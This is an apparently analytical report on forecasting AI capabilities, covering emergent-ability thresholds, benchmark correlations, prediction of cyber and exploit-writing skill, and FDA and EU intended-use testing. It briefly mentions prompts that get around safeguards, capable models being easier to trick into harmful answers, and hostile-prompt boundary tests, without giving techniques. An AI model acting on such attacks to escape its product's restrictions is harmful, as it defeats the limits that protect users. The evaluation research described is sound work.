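Forecasts can also fail without a sudden jump. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examines 46 tasks from earlier work and finds smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. As models grew, performance on other tasks got worse, went up and down, or showed no trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (January 2026) still describes forecasting task performance as a challenge, even with carefully chosen metrics.

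### Thresholds in training loss

Pretraining lowers a model's loss, the average of −log(probability given to the correct next token). The loss falls very predictably as developers use more computing power. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) asked whether loss predicts skills better than model size does. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests.

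Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four tests were exam questions and school mathematics problems, each in English and Chinese. On these, models scored at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, which means giving the correct next token a probability of about 11% (geometric mean). The improvement started suddenly, but scores then climbed gradually.

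The thresholds on both sets of exam questions remained when the team used continuous metrics. The Brier score did begin to improve earlier, but that was misleading. A model that knows nothing can reach 0.75 on a four-option question by giving every option a probability of one quarter, since

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75,

and the models did no better than 0.75 before the threshold. They had only become less confidently wrong. This weakens the case that a smooth Brier score proves a skill was growing all along.

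Du and colleagues suspect that the exam questions showed a threshold because they were harder. Learning how to answer multiple-choice questions probably doesn't explain the threshold in this experiment, because a reading test with a similar format showed none.

The figure of 2.2 doesn't carry over to other models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, trained two series of models on the same sources in different proportions and found that models trained with the same amount of computing could score differently. Public models with the same average loss on the test material could also score differently. Giving more weight to the tokens that matter for a particular skill improved predictions on six benchmarks. Average loss gives a comma the same weight as the key number in a calculation,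 so it makes sense that it would miss some specialist skills.

### Fine-tuning as an early warning

A model that scores at chance may still be close to acquiring a skill. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning on a task makes weaker models start to succeed at it, and that more examples bring the starting point forward. They fitted the relationship

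E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C,

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, E is the training loss at which scores begin to rise above chance, and k, α and C are constants that they estimated from the results. Extending the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt predicts when a model will succeed without fine-tuning.

The team fitted the curve using only models with 3 billion parameters, then checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. The curve accurately located the starting point on all four benchmarks. When the team also left the stronger 3-billion-parameter models out of the fit, they could still predict success at 4.3 times the computing power on MMLU and 3.9 times on school mathematics, but only 2.3 and 1.9 times on the other two benchmarks.

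That warning is useful but short. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 used about 13 times as much computing as the 13-billion version, so a developer going straight from one to the other could have passed the point where a skill starts to appear without warning. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI had forecast some of GPT-4's scores from models that used a thousandth of the computing, though on tasks where the smaller models were already succeeding.

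They also tried a harder programming benchmark, APPS, on which Meta's largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that a model trained in the same way would begin to succeed at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not test the prediction because no such model existed.

The method may work less well for agents doing tasks that combine many skills, such as writing exploits. It also needs a set of examples, so someone has to suspect that a skill exists before they can look for it.

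### The same training, different skills

Most studies of scale train one model of each size, but the result depends partly on the random seed, a number that sets the model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could add the longer numbers and another that mostly couldn't.

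The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size. But the most common result jumped from failure to success, and the scores of a single series of increasingly large models could jump too. The first successes appeared abruptly, once models reached a certain minimum capacity, but well before most models could do the task. One model's failure is therefore weak evidence that models of its size can't learn a skill. If a fifth of training runs would produce the skill, a developer who trains only one model has an 80% chance of missing it.

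The split also appeared under a continuous metric based on the model's worst token in each answer. Zhao and colleagues found it in real language models too, although to save money they reset the upper layers of existing models instead of training new ones from scratch. They did this 80 times with a 500-million-parameter model and retrained each copy on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When those questions made up 10% of the data, some copies scored near zero because they never learned to give a valid answer, while others reached chance or better. The copies' training loss showed no such split, so it couldn't be used to tell which ones had learned the format. A model three times the size learned the format in every run.

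Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models for the cause. They used Pythia, a family of research models saved throughout training, and compared ten runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes. On a task that required repeating an earlier sequence, some small models never succeeded, but all ten did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models generally learned sooner. In each successful run, the probability of the correct answer stayed very low and then rose sharply over a short stretch of training.

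The jump coincided with changes in the model's attention heads, the parts that select which earlier words to use. When the team copied the attention patterns from just after the jump into the model from just before it, the earlier model gained most of the improvement. This is good evidence of a real change inside the model, because copying the patterns could not have had this effect if the jump came only from the choice of scoring.

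### Which jumps survive a change of metric?

When a test only accepts a perfect long answer, the scoring can create a jump that mostly disappears with partial credit, as GPT-3's arithmetic shows. But an abrupt start can remain even with partial credit, as it did on the exam questions. The split between training runs and the sudden changes within a run can also remain. Some skills therefore do appear suddenly, at least in small models.

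It is less clear how much this matters for the specialist skills of current models. The clearest internal changes involve simple abilities, such as copying a sequence, which large models learn reliably. A difficult skill may draw on hundreds of such abilities, and their jumps could average out into steady progress. The skill could also depend on one missing ability and appear as soon as the model learns it. These studies are also mostly about pretraining, while much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, which can change a skill without changing the pretraining loss.

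For exploits, the evidence favours a mixture of real improvement and harsh scoring, since Mythos Preview's lead was smaller on tests that gave credit for partial progress. Outsiders would have had trouble seeing even a smooth improvement, because they can test only released models. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo ran their tests, OpenAI offered GPT-3 models with 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters but none in between. Developers can fill a gap like that by testing copies of a model saved during training, whereas better metrics alone can't.

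## How well do general benchmarks predict a specialist skill?

Testing a model's skill at virology or writing exploits takes experts, time and money, while almost every new model comes with general benchmark scores. If those scores closely predicted specialist ones, developers could skip many specialist tests. Scores on very different tests rise together across several years of models. But a developer usually wants to know how well one new model will do at one skill, and general scores are much less useful for predicting that.

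### One scale for models and questions

Researchers who combine scores from different tests often borrow a method from school exams. An item response model describes how the chance of a correct answer depends on both the test-taker and the question. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, use the standard version, which has two parameters per question:

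P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(aθ + d)).

Here θ is the model's ability, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across models. The discrimination a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and d is the question's easiness.

On a fairly hard question with d = −1 and a = 1.5, an average model has a 27% chance of answering correctly, a model one standard deviation better has 62%, and a model two standard deviations better has 88%. If a is only 0.3, the three chances are 27%, 33% and 40%, so the answer reveals little about which model is stronger. A badly worded question might have a value of a this low.

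The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same curve to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α a slope that plays the part of discrimination. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The team fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible combinations. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, because other models link the tests they did take. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks and also publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics.

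Ho and colleagues use a single index of ability for simplicity, though they acknowledge that ability isn't really one number. The index works well on average. Among benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81% of the variation between models, though those same scores had gone into the index. A better check used METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons, while the typical single benchmark explained 62%. METR's tasks are largely about software, so a general index can predict at least one specialist skill fairly well across years of models.

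### How closely scores rise together

Epoch AI also compares benchmarks in pairs, using rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put models in exactly the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median is 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and falls only to 0.68 for two in different categories.

Xie and colleagues found even higher correlations between the 56 subjects they studied in MMLU, the broad academic test. Across 4,272 models, the median correlation between two subjects was 0.916. But every subject used the same four-option format, and about 98% of the models were community-made variants of a small number of base models. The high correlations may therefore mostly reflect that better base models score higher in every subject. Even so, the lowest correlation was only 0.489, so scores in two subjects of the same exam can be fairly weakly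 related.

When scores on most benchmarks rise together, a single statistical dimension, which researchers call the general capability factor, accounts for most of the variation in scores. One way to find it is principal component analysis, which starts by finding the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that this first component captured nearly 80% of the variation among 77 pretrained models, and that the first three together captured about 97%. In Epoch AI's larger but less complete collection of scores, the first component captured only about half. The figure depends heavily on which models and benchmarks are included.

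In an older study, hazardous knowledge closely followed general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined 12 benchmarks into a general score and compared it with scores on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons. Across a few dozen chat models, the correlations were 0.875 for biology, 0.860 for cybersecurity and 0.811 for chemistry. They appear with minus signs in the paper because it counts less hazardous knowledge as safer. The general benchmarks correlated with one another at only 0.675 on average, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the other three because a combined score is less noisy than a single test.

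WMDP tests what a model knows, not whether it can write a working exploit. Some of its correlation with the general score may come from skill at multiple-choice tests, which raises both scores.

General ability was a poor guide to how models behaved. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to trick into harmful answers, with correlations between ability and resistance of −0.28 to −0.43 for three kinds of attack. How well a model's confidence matched its accuracy was only weakly related to how accurate it was. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, 2026) examined eight safety benchmarks across 192 models and needed three factors to explain most of the differences: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. A test of a released model in a dangerous field measures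 both skill and willingness, so a low score from a highly capable model may only mean that it refused.

### A second dimension

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in benchmark scores that a general factor doesn't explain. The next component has positive weights for agentic tests, such as operating a computer or doing office work in a simulated company, and negative weights for vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, which explains the title, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The component was only borderline significant compared with random data, but it fits Anthropic's known focus on agentic coding.

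This small second component may matter more for exploit writing than its size suggests, because writing an exploit is agentic work. Two models with the same general score could differ widely on it.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Either world would produce high correlations between benchmark scores.

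If benchmark scores correlate because they reflect a general underlying ability, a skill nobody trained for would rise along with the rest. If they correlate because developers improve many skills at once, an untrained skill would rise only if it was close to one of those. Most of the benchmarks behind these correlations are well known, and many measure skills that companies deliberately train. High correlations between them are therefore weak evidence about a skill that no company is working on.

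The filtering experiments show that general benchmarks can fail to predict a specialist skill. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored at chance on hazardous biology while their general scores stayed the same. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that was not in their training data to see whether the results follow the general factor, though outsiders rarely know what the training data left out.

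### Is the common factor weakening?

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tracked the general factor over time using four benchmarks: MMLU, HumanEval and two sets of mathematics problems. The first component's share of the variation peaked at 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024. It then fell to 80%, and later to 64% among models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer sees this as a sign of specialisation, as some developers began training models to reason at length.

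That may be right, but the last group contained only four models. Saturation could also have caused the drop. Once most models score close to the maximum on a test, the remaining differences are mostly noise, so they correlate only weakly with other scores.

More recent data show no collapse. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a leaderboard from July 2026 with twelve mostly newer benchmarks. Among the 96 model configurations with a complete set of scores, the first component captured 79% of the variation, and every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated. (A configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting, so one model can appear several times.)

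The ADeLe Team, a group of evaluation researchers, objects that all such analyses depend on which models are in the sample. If every model in a generation has some ability, or none does, the ability causes no differences between them and the analysis can't find it. Before 2026, such an analysis would have missed the ability to write full exploits, since almost every model failed at it.

### From a correlation to an expected error

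A correlation of 0.68 sounds high, but a prediction based on it can be far off. Suppose researchers put scores on a general test and a specialist test on scales with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the correlation is r, the best straight-line prediction of the specialist score is r times the general score, and the typical error is

√(1 − r²).

If the correlation is 0.68 and a model gets an average score on the general test, its predicted specialist score is 0, with a typical error of 0.73. Without the general test, the typical error would be 1. The last column below shows the chance that, of two models picked at random, the one with the better general score also has the better specialist score. That chance is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation.

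| Correlation | Where it comes from | Typical error | Better model correctly picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.916 | Two MMLU subjects, median | 0.40 | 87% |
| 0.79 | Two benchmarks in one category, median | 0.61 | 79% |
| 0.68 | Two benchmarks in different categories, median | 0.73 | 74% |
| 0.489 | Two MMLU subjects, lowest | 0.87 | 66% |

The error formula assumes that the relationship is a straight line and that the new model comes from the same population as the old ones. The last column also assumes that the two scores follow a joint normal distribution. Epoch AI's figures are rank correlations, but the formula uses Pearson correlations. If the scores are jointly normal, converting the figures would lower the errors slightly, from 0.61 to 0.59 and from 0.73 to 0.72.

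The least safe assumption is that the new model resembles the old ones, because a developer who worries about an unexpected skill is worried that the new model may differ from them. The correlations also vary a lot around the medians. Half of all benchmark pairs have lower correlations, and pairs that include a test of a narrow skill, such as troubleshooting virology experiments, may well be in that half.

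### Years of models or two current ones?

Most of these correlations come from models released over several years. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Opus 4.5 would outscore GPT-2 on almost any test, so comparisons like this one raise the correlation but don't help anyone choose between two current models. Epoch AI warns that scores on different tests may correlate less when the models were released close together.

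The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Suppose the general scores of current models vary only u times as much as those of all the models in the study, while the prediction errors stay the same size. The correlation among current models is then

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

With u = 0.3, a correlation of 0.79 drops to 0.36, and one of 0.68 drops to 0.27.

If two current models' general scores differ by 0.3, a correlation of 0.79 means we would expect their specialist scores to differ by about 0.24 (0.79 × 0.3). Each prediction has a typical error of 0.61, so the typical error in the difference is about 0.87 (0.61 × √2), more than three times the expected difference. The model with the higher general score would be the better specialist only about 61% of the time. Current models may vary less than older ones in how well they turn general ability into specialist skill, in which case the forecast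 would be more accurate.

In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Removing the effect of date reduced that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%, though with so few models the true change could be anywhere from a slight increase to a fall of more than 30 points. Zhu concludes that a leaderboard comparing models released months apart ranks them largely on a factor that tracks release date.

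### Forecasting stronger models from weaker ones

Developers also want to know what the next, stronger model will do. Few outsiders can afford to train a series of models of increasing size, so Ruan and colleagues used models others had already released, in a method they call observational scaling laws.

They first reduced each model's scores on standard benchmarks to three numbers, S₁, S₂ and S₃, which roughly represent general ability, reasoning and programming. They then fitted a curve for the task they wanted to predict:

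log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + c,

where p is the success rate and the βs and c come from the weaker models' results. Putting a stronger model's three numbers into the formula gives a forecast. Within a family of models, such as the different sizes of Llama 2, each S also rises steadily with the logarithm of training computing. Families differ in how efficiently they turn computing into ability, and the method avoids this problem by using the ability itself.

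Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves on 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then checked them on 30 larger models. The forecasts were accurate on several tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Forecasts based on training compute alone were much worse. Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024 and found that September that they still worked well on 20 newer models. This test is more convincing than a good fit to old data because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to suit the results.

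The scores of weaker models could also be used to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent. Programming ability carried a lot of weight in those forecasts. But the researchers held out only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one agent benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other, so the result rests on three scores. Both benchmarks also average over many kinds of task, which hides unusual results on individual tasks.

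Like OpenAI's forecasts of GPT-4's scores, the method needs some weaker models that have already begun to succeed at the task.

### Filling in a missing score

A related approach predicts a model's score on a benchmark it has not been run on. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) introduces BenchPress, which uses a public table of scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Two numbers per model are enough to reproduce most of the pattern in the table, so BenchPress can estimate many of the missing scores. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) applies the idea to agentic tests and finds that scores on one benchmark can predict scores on another to within 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the typical error was 0.221 for at least one benchmark.

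BenchPress can't reliably predict the scores of a model whose pattern of strengths has no close match in the table, and a model with an unexpected specialist skill is such a model. The BenchPress paper also doesn't test the method on robotics, audio or scientific simulators, so it leaves open whether two numbers would be enough there.

Zhu tested the approach more strictly on four benchmarks of economically useful work, including professional assignments and tasks in a programmer's terminal. Zhu predicted results on each one using only the other eleven benchmarks, and recalculated the factors each time so that they contained no information from the benchmark being predicted. The errors below are in standard deviations, averaged over the four benchmarks.

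| Information used | Typical error | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 0.74 | 46% |
| Average of the other eleven benchmarks | 0.47 | 77% |
| Three factors from the other eleven | 0.43 | 81% |

The single average predicted very well, with an error that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.88 under the earlier formula. That is far higher than the correlation between a typical pair of benchmarks, because averaging eleven tests removes much of the noise in each. The three factors did slightly better, and the improvement was too consistent to be chance. So the other benchmarks contain some useful information that is lost in one general score, even though only one factor was worth keeping by standard statistical rules.

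That conclusion depends on the prediction method. The three factors did better than the single average with linear methods, which predict with a weighted sum and fitted best. The single average did better with methods based on decision trees, but those fitted worse.

The test was also easier than forecasting an unfamiliar skill, because when Zhu withheld one economic benchmark, the other three, which measure similar work, remained among the eleven. Zhu notes that withholding all four would be a sharper test. The models being predicted also came from the same leaderboard as those used for fitting, so the results show how well researchers can fill gaps in a table rather than predict next year's models.

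*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) criticises earlier methods of estimating missing scores for using only a model's total on each benchmark, and reports better predictions from the model's answers to individual questions. Two models can both score 70% but fail completely different questions, and those failures might reveal a gap in one field that the total hides.

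### Do mathematics and science predict hacking?

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) directly tests predictions from one field to another. It examines whether transcripts, the records of how models solved problems, reveal more about their ability than scores do. It uses only easy problems that a model solved correctly, so the score provides no information.

In the best method, a language model reads two correct solutions to the same problem and predicts which came from the more capable model. The researchers combine many such predictions into an estimate of a new model's ability, calibrated on models from the previous half-year. They check this estimate against the new model's results on harder problems. Their main tests covered 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026.

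| Transcripts used | Average squared error in predicting cyber ability |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 0.26 |
| Programming | 0.33 |
| Science | 0.94 |
| Mathematics | 1.16 |
| None (average of the older models) | 1.39 |

When used to predict a new model's cybersecurity skill, mathematics transcripts gave 4.4 times the squared error of cybersecurity transcripts, and science transcripts gave 3.6 times. The typical error was therefore about twice as large for both. Neither did significantly better than ignoring the transcripts and assuming that the new model was as good as the average older one. Programming transcripts were almost as useful as cybersecurity transcripts.

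Programming and security transcripts predicted mathematical and scientific ability about as well as transcripts from those fields did, but the reverse was not true. A plausible reason is that an agent working on a security exercise has to reason as well as use tools, while a mathematics solution doesn't show whether a model can recover when a command fails. In a separate test, hiding the tool use in security transcripts raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.79.

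Mathematics and hacking may still be related skills despite these results. The programming and security problems were both agentic and the others were not, so the format may matter more than the subject. The judge also did poorly at predicting mathematical ability from mathematics transcripts, so it was unlikely to predict other abilities from them. The study also compares transcripts rather than scores, and a model's score on hard mathematics might predict its cyber ability better than its solutions to easy problems do. For developers who want early warning of exploit writing, though, agentic programming tests look like a better place to start than science exams.

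### Matching a model to a task

ADeLe instead rates what each question demands and compares this with what the model can do. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 scales, which run from 0 upwards. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. A language model used written rules for these scales to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.

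The team then ran 15 models on the questions and estimated each model's level on every scale from how its success rate fell as the demands on that scale rose. In a simplified example with four scales, a model with levels (1, 2, 4, 2) will probably fail a question with demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because the question requires level 4 on the second scale and the model has only level 2. A single overall score would hide this weakness, since the model's average level is well above the question's average demand.

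To predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, the ADeLe Team trained a small program on the demand ratings and each model's record of successes and failures. For GPT-4o, the team reports a score of 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks and 0.85 on unfamiliar tasks. A score of 0.85 means that if we pick one question GPT-4o got right and one it got wrong, the program gives the first a higher chance of success 85% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Across the 15 models, scores on unfamiliar tasks ranged from 0.73 to 0.85.

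Rating tests by the abilities they demand could help predict specialist skills, because researchers can rate a new test before running any model on it. A question about a failed virology experiment might require a lot of biological knowledge and moderately good reasoning. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's knowledge depends mostly on its size, whereas training it to reason at length improves its quantitative and logical reasoning. If a developer improved only an existing model's reasoning, it could expect more progress on questions the model had failed because of poor reasoning than on those it had failed because of missing knowledge.

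Another advantage of a model's ADeLe profile is that it doesn't depend on how other models perform, whereas the model's ECI value can shift when Epoch AI adds other models or benchmarks. The profile does depend on the scales that the team chose, so it would miss any skill that those scales don't capture. All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, and the ADeLe Team is calling for new versions because models and agents have improved so much since then.

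### What breaks a forecast?

Every method here relies on data from past models, so it can fail when a developer changes how it trains new ones. If a company adds thousands of security exercises to a model's training, the model's cyber skill may jump while its general score hardly moves. Ho and colleagues found smaller differences of this kind in ordinary releases. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing real bugs, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Even a forecast based on cyber tests alone can miss a jump, as Mythos Preview's seven-month lead on Epoch AI's cyber index shows.

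Training can also cause forecasts based on general benchmarks to overestimate a model's specialist skills, because a developer that trains hard for the popular benchmarks may raise those scores without improving much else.

Even a broad change in training methods can make a forecast inaccurate. The transcript study found that judges from late 2024 badly underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models in early 2025, by two to three units on its ability scale. The average squared error was 6.20 for the five reasoning models and 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. Hiding the reasoning from the judges roughly halved the error, but it was still far too high. The judges had learned from older models what a capable model's solution looked like, and the reasoning models' solutions looked different.

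Saturated benchmarks cause a different problem, because the logistic curve flattens near the top. With a slope of 1, raising a model's capability by one unit raises its score from 50% to 73% if its capability started level with the benchmark's difficulty. If it started four units above, the same improvement raises its score from 98.2% to 99.3%, or about two more correct answers on a 200-question test. A few mistakes in the answer key could hide that gain completely. A forecast based on the saturated test would then be the same for both versions of the model, although the improved one might be much better at a harder specialist task.

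Models rarely score above zero on very hard new tests, so researchers can't tell how close a model is to succeeding. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, which would make a model look further from success than it is.

A small direct test can sometimes replace a forecast. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used an item response model to choose each question based on the tested model's earlier answers. On several safety benchmarks, about ten questions were enough to estimate the full score, which cut the cost by 97% to 99%. The method only works once many models have answered the full set, because researchers need to know how difficult each question is and how well it separates high-scoring models from low-scoring ones. They would not yet have that information for a new test of exploit writing, a task at which few models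 have succeeded.

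## What does testing only for the intended use miss?

If scores in other fields can't reliably predict a specialist skill, someone has to decide which skills to test directly. Product regulators base that choice on the intended use, meaning the purpose a developer or seller states for a model or product. This works for a blood-pressure monitor, which can do little besides measure blood pressure. But a general-purpose model can do a great deal that its seller never mentions, and tests based on the intended use leave all of that out.

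### Where the practice comes from

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) bases its regulation of medical devices on their intended use. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) defines this as the general purpose of a product or its function, according to the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for its labelling. A company can show that intent through what it says, how it designs the product or how it distributes it. Intended use determines whether a product counts as a medical device and helps determine how much evidence the maker must supply. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, most of the roughly 1,450 AI devices on the US market got there after their makers showed that they were "substantially equivalent" to an older device in intended use, technology and performance.

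European product safety law uses the same idea, and the EU's AI Act borrowed it. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the Act's terms. "Intended purpose" is the use that the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, and "performance" is a system's ability to achieve that purpose. By this definition, the ability to write exploits has no effect on a customer-service chatbot's performance.

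The FDA paper gives an example of how a general model makes this approach harder to apply. In it, people use an app to look up whether a herb and a drug are known to interact. The FDA generally doesn't enforce its device rules against such apps, because the risk is low. If the company replaces the lookup with a generative model, the stated purpose stays the same, but the app might now give treatment advice that nobody had planned to offer or test, such as telling a patient to switch to a different herb and drug.

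### Three premises against it

The argument against testing only for the intended use has three premises: a general-purpose model has skills beyond its stated purpose, users can access those skills, and harm depends on what users can access rather than on what the seller intended.

The first premise is almost certainly true of general-purpose models. For example, Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 can write exploits even though it was not deliberately trained on security tasks. The premise is false for many other AI products. A small model that has only learned to sort headlines about gold has no hidden knowledge of virology, and GraphCast can only forecast weather.

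Whether users can reach the extra skills depends on the product. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* points to evidence that carefully written prompts can get around safeguards and draw out responses the provider never intended. Often people can reach these skills without such prompts. In a study mentioned by MedTech Dive, a trade publication, nearly a quarter of people who used language models said they had used one for mental health. The FDA doesn't currently oversee commercial chatbots, so chatbots used this way face none of the tests that a medical device would.

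A product can also block access to nearly all of a model's skills. Suppose a bank uses a large model to label headlines as good, bad or neutral for gold, and its software discards any other output. A customer sees only one of those three words, however good the model is at chemistry. Open-weight models are at the other extreme, because people can run them without the seller's product. Even when customers can use a model only through a product, the developer's staff can use it before release, and a thief who copies its parameters can use it without any of the product's limits.

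The third premise is too strong. An exploit works equally well whatever the seller intended, but access to a skill isn't enough to cause harm. In the laboratory trial, beginners who had language models completed the core tasks no more often than those who had only the internet. Some harm comes from a lack of skill, as when a medical product misses a stroke, and tests for the intended use are the right way to catch that.

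With that change, the argument still works for misuse. People can only misuse skills they can reach, so a seller with a list of the reachable skills only has to worry about misuse of those. Tests of the intended use don't produce such a list, which is a reason to add other tests but not to drop the ones companies already run.

### What intended-use testing gets right

Accuracy has little meaning without a setting. Suppose a product correctly flags 90% of people who have a disease and correctly clears 90% of people who don't. In a specialist clinic where half the patients have the disease, 90% of its flags are right. In a screening programme where 1% of people have it, the share falls to

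(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 8%.

The model is the same in both places, so no test of the model alone could show which figure applies. Fairness can't be judged from the model alone either. To find out whether a tool for screening job applications disadvantages women, a tester needs to know who applies, what the job requires and what the employer does with the scores.

Who uses a device and what it is compared with also matter. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency is considering whether products for patients carry more risk than products for clinicians, because patients may be less able to spot a bad answer. Digital Health Insights'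 *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the FDA paper's suggestion that a device might have to match a panel of qualified clinicians or a median clinician, and that some tests might cover a clinician and device working together.

Defenders of intended-use testing also point out, correctly, that nobody can test everything, but a narrow purpose doesn't solve that problem. Generative medical devices have a defined use, yet in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, Eglovitch (2026) quotes the agency's view that their possible inputs and outputs may be too numerous for traditional testing. The FDA tentatively proposes treating such a device more like a medical student, with a broad exam followed by some checks in realistic conditions.

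Exams work for students partly because someone who can answer hard questions can nearly always answer easy ones. The ChemBench results showed that models are less consistent, so their exams need many more easy questions than exams for people do. A more basic problem, which Lenz (2026) raises in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is that the FDA paper doesn't discuss how companies should write the design requirements that would determine the pass marks.

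A developer can't test a model for every skill beyond its stated purpose, but it can skip most of them because skills like solving crosswords won't hurt anyone. It only needs to test for a short list of skills that could do serious damage.

The best argument for intended-use testing is that a product can restrict its model. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices approved, says the FDA cleared an UpDoc product in December 2025 that uses a language model for conversation, with a fixed protocol underneath. In September 2026, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI. Both may be right, because the FDA reserves that term for devices in which generative AI is integral to the output or function, and UpDoc's fixed protocol may do the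 part that the FDA regulates.

But checking that a restriction holds requires asking the product for things it isn't supposed to do. Although the FDA starts from intended use, its paper includes such a test among ten proposed elements, under the name "scope maintenance and boundary adherence". According to Innolitics, the test covers hostile prompts, emotional manipulation and long conversations that gradually leave the permitted subject. A product that refuses too much would also fail.

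### Testing a model and testing a product

A model is a set of trained parameters. A product built on it adds instructions, filters, tools and an interface, and serves a particular group of users. Thousands of products may use the same model, and the company that sells a product often had no part in training the model.

| Question | Who can best answer it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do with no restrictions? | Model developer | Can switch filters off and fine-tune the model |
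| Did related training produce the skill? | Model developer | Has the training records |
| Is the product accurate for its users? | Product maker | Knows the users, data and setting |
| Do the product's restrictions hold? | Product maker | Can attack the finished product |
| Is one group of people treated worse? | Product maker and its customer | The customer sees the decisions |

Outside evaluators can do some of the developer's testing if they get access to the model, as the AI Security Institute did with Mythos Preview. Anyone with enough computing power can test the unrestricted version of an open-weight model.

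The FDA proposes to evaluate the finished device "and not the foundation model standing alone". A foundation model is a general model that other companies adapt. This approach makes sense for accuracy, but it is demanding for device makers, who may struggle to learn how another company trained the model. The FDA has long held that a manufacturer using bought-in software "generally gives up software life cycle control" but is still responsible for the device. A model developer can update its model while the device maker changes nothing, and the device maker's test results then apply only to the earlier version of the product.

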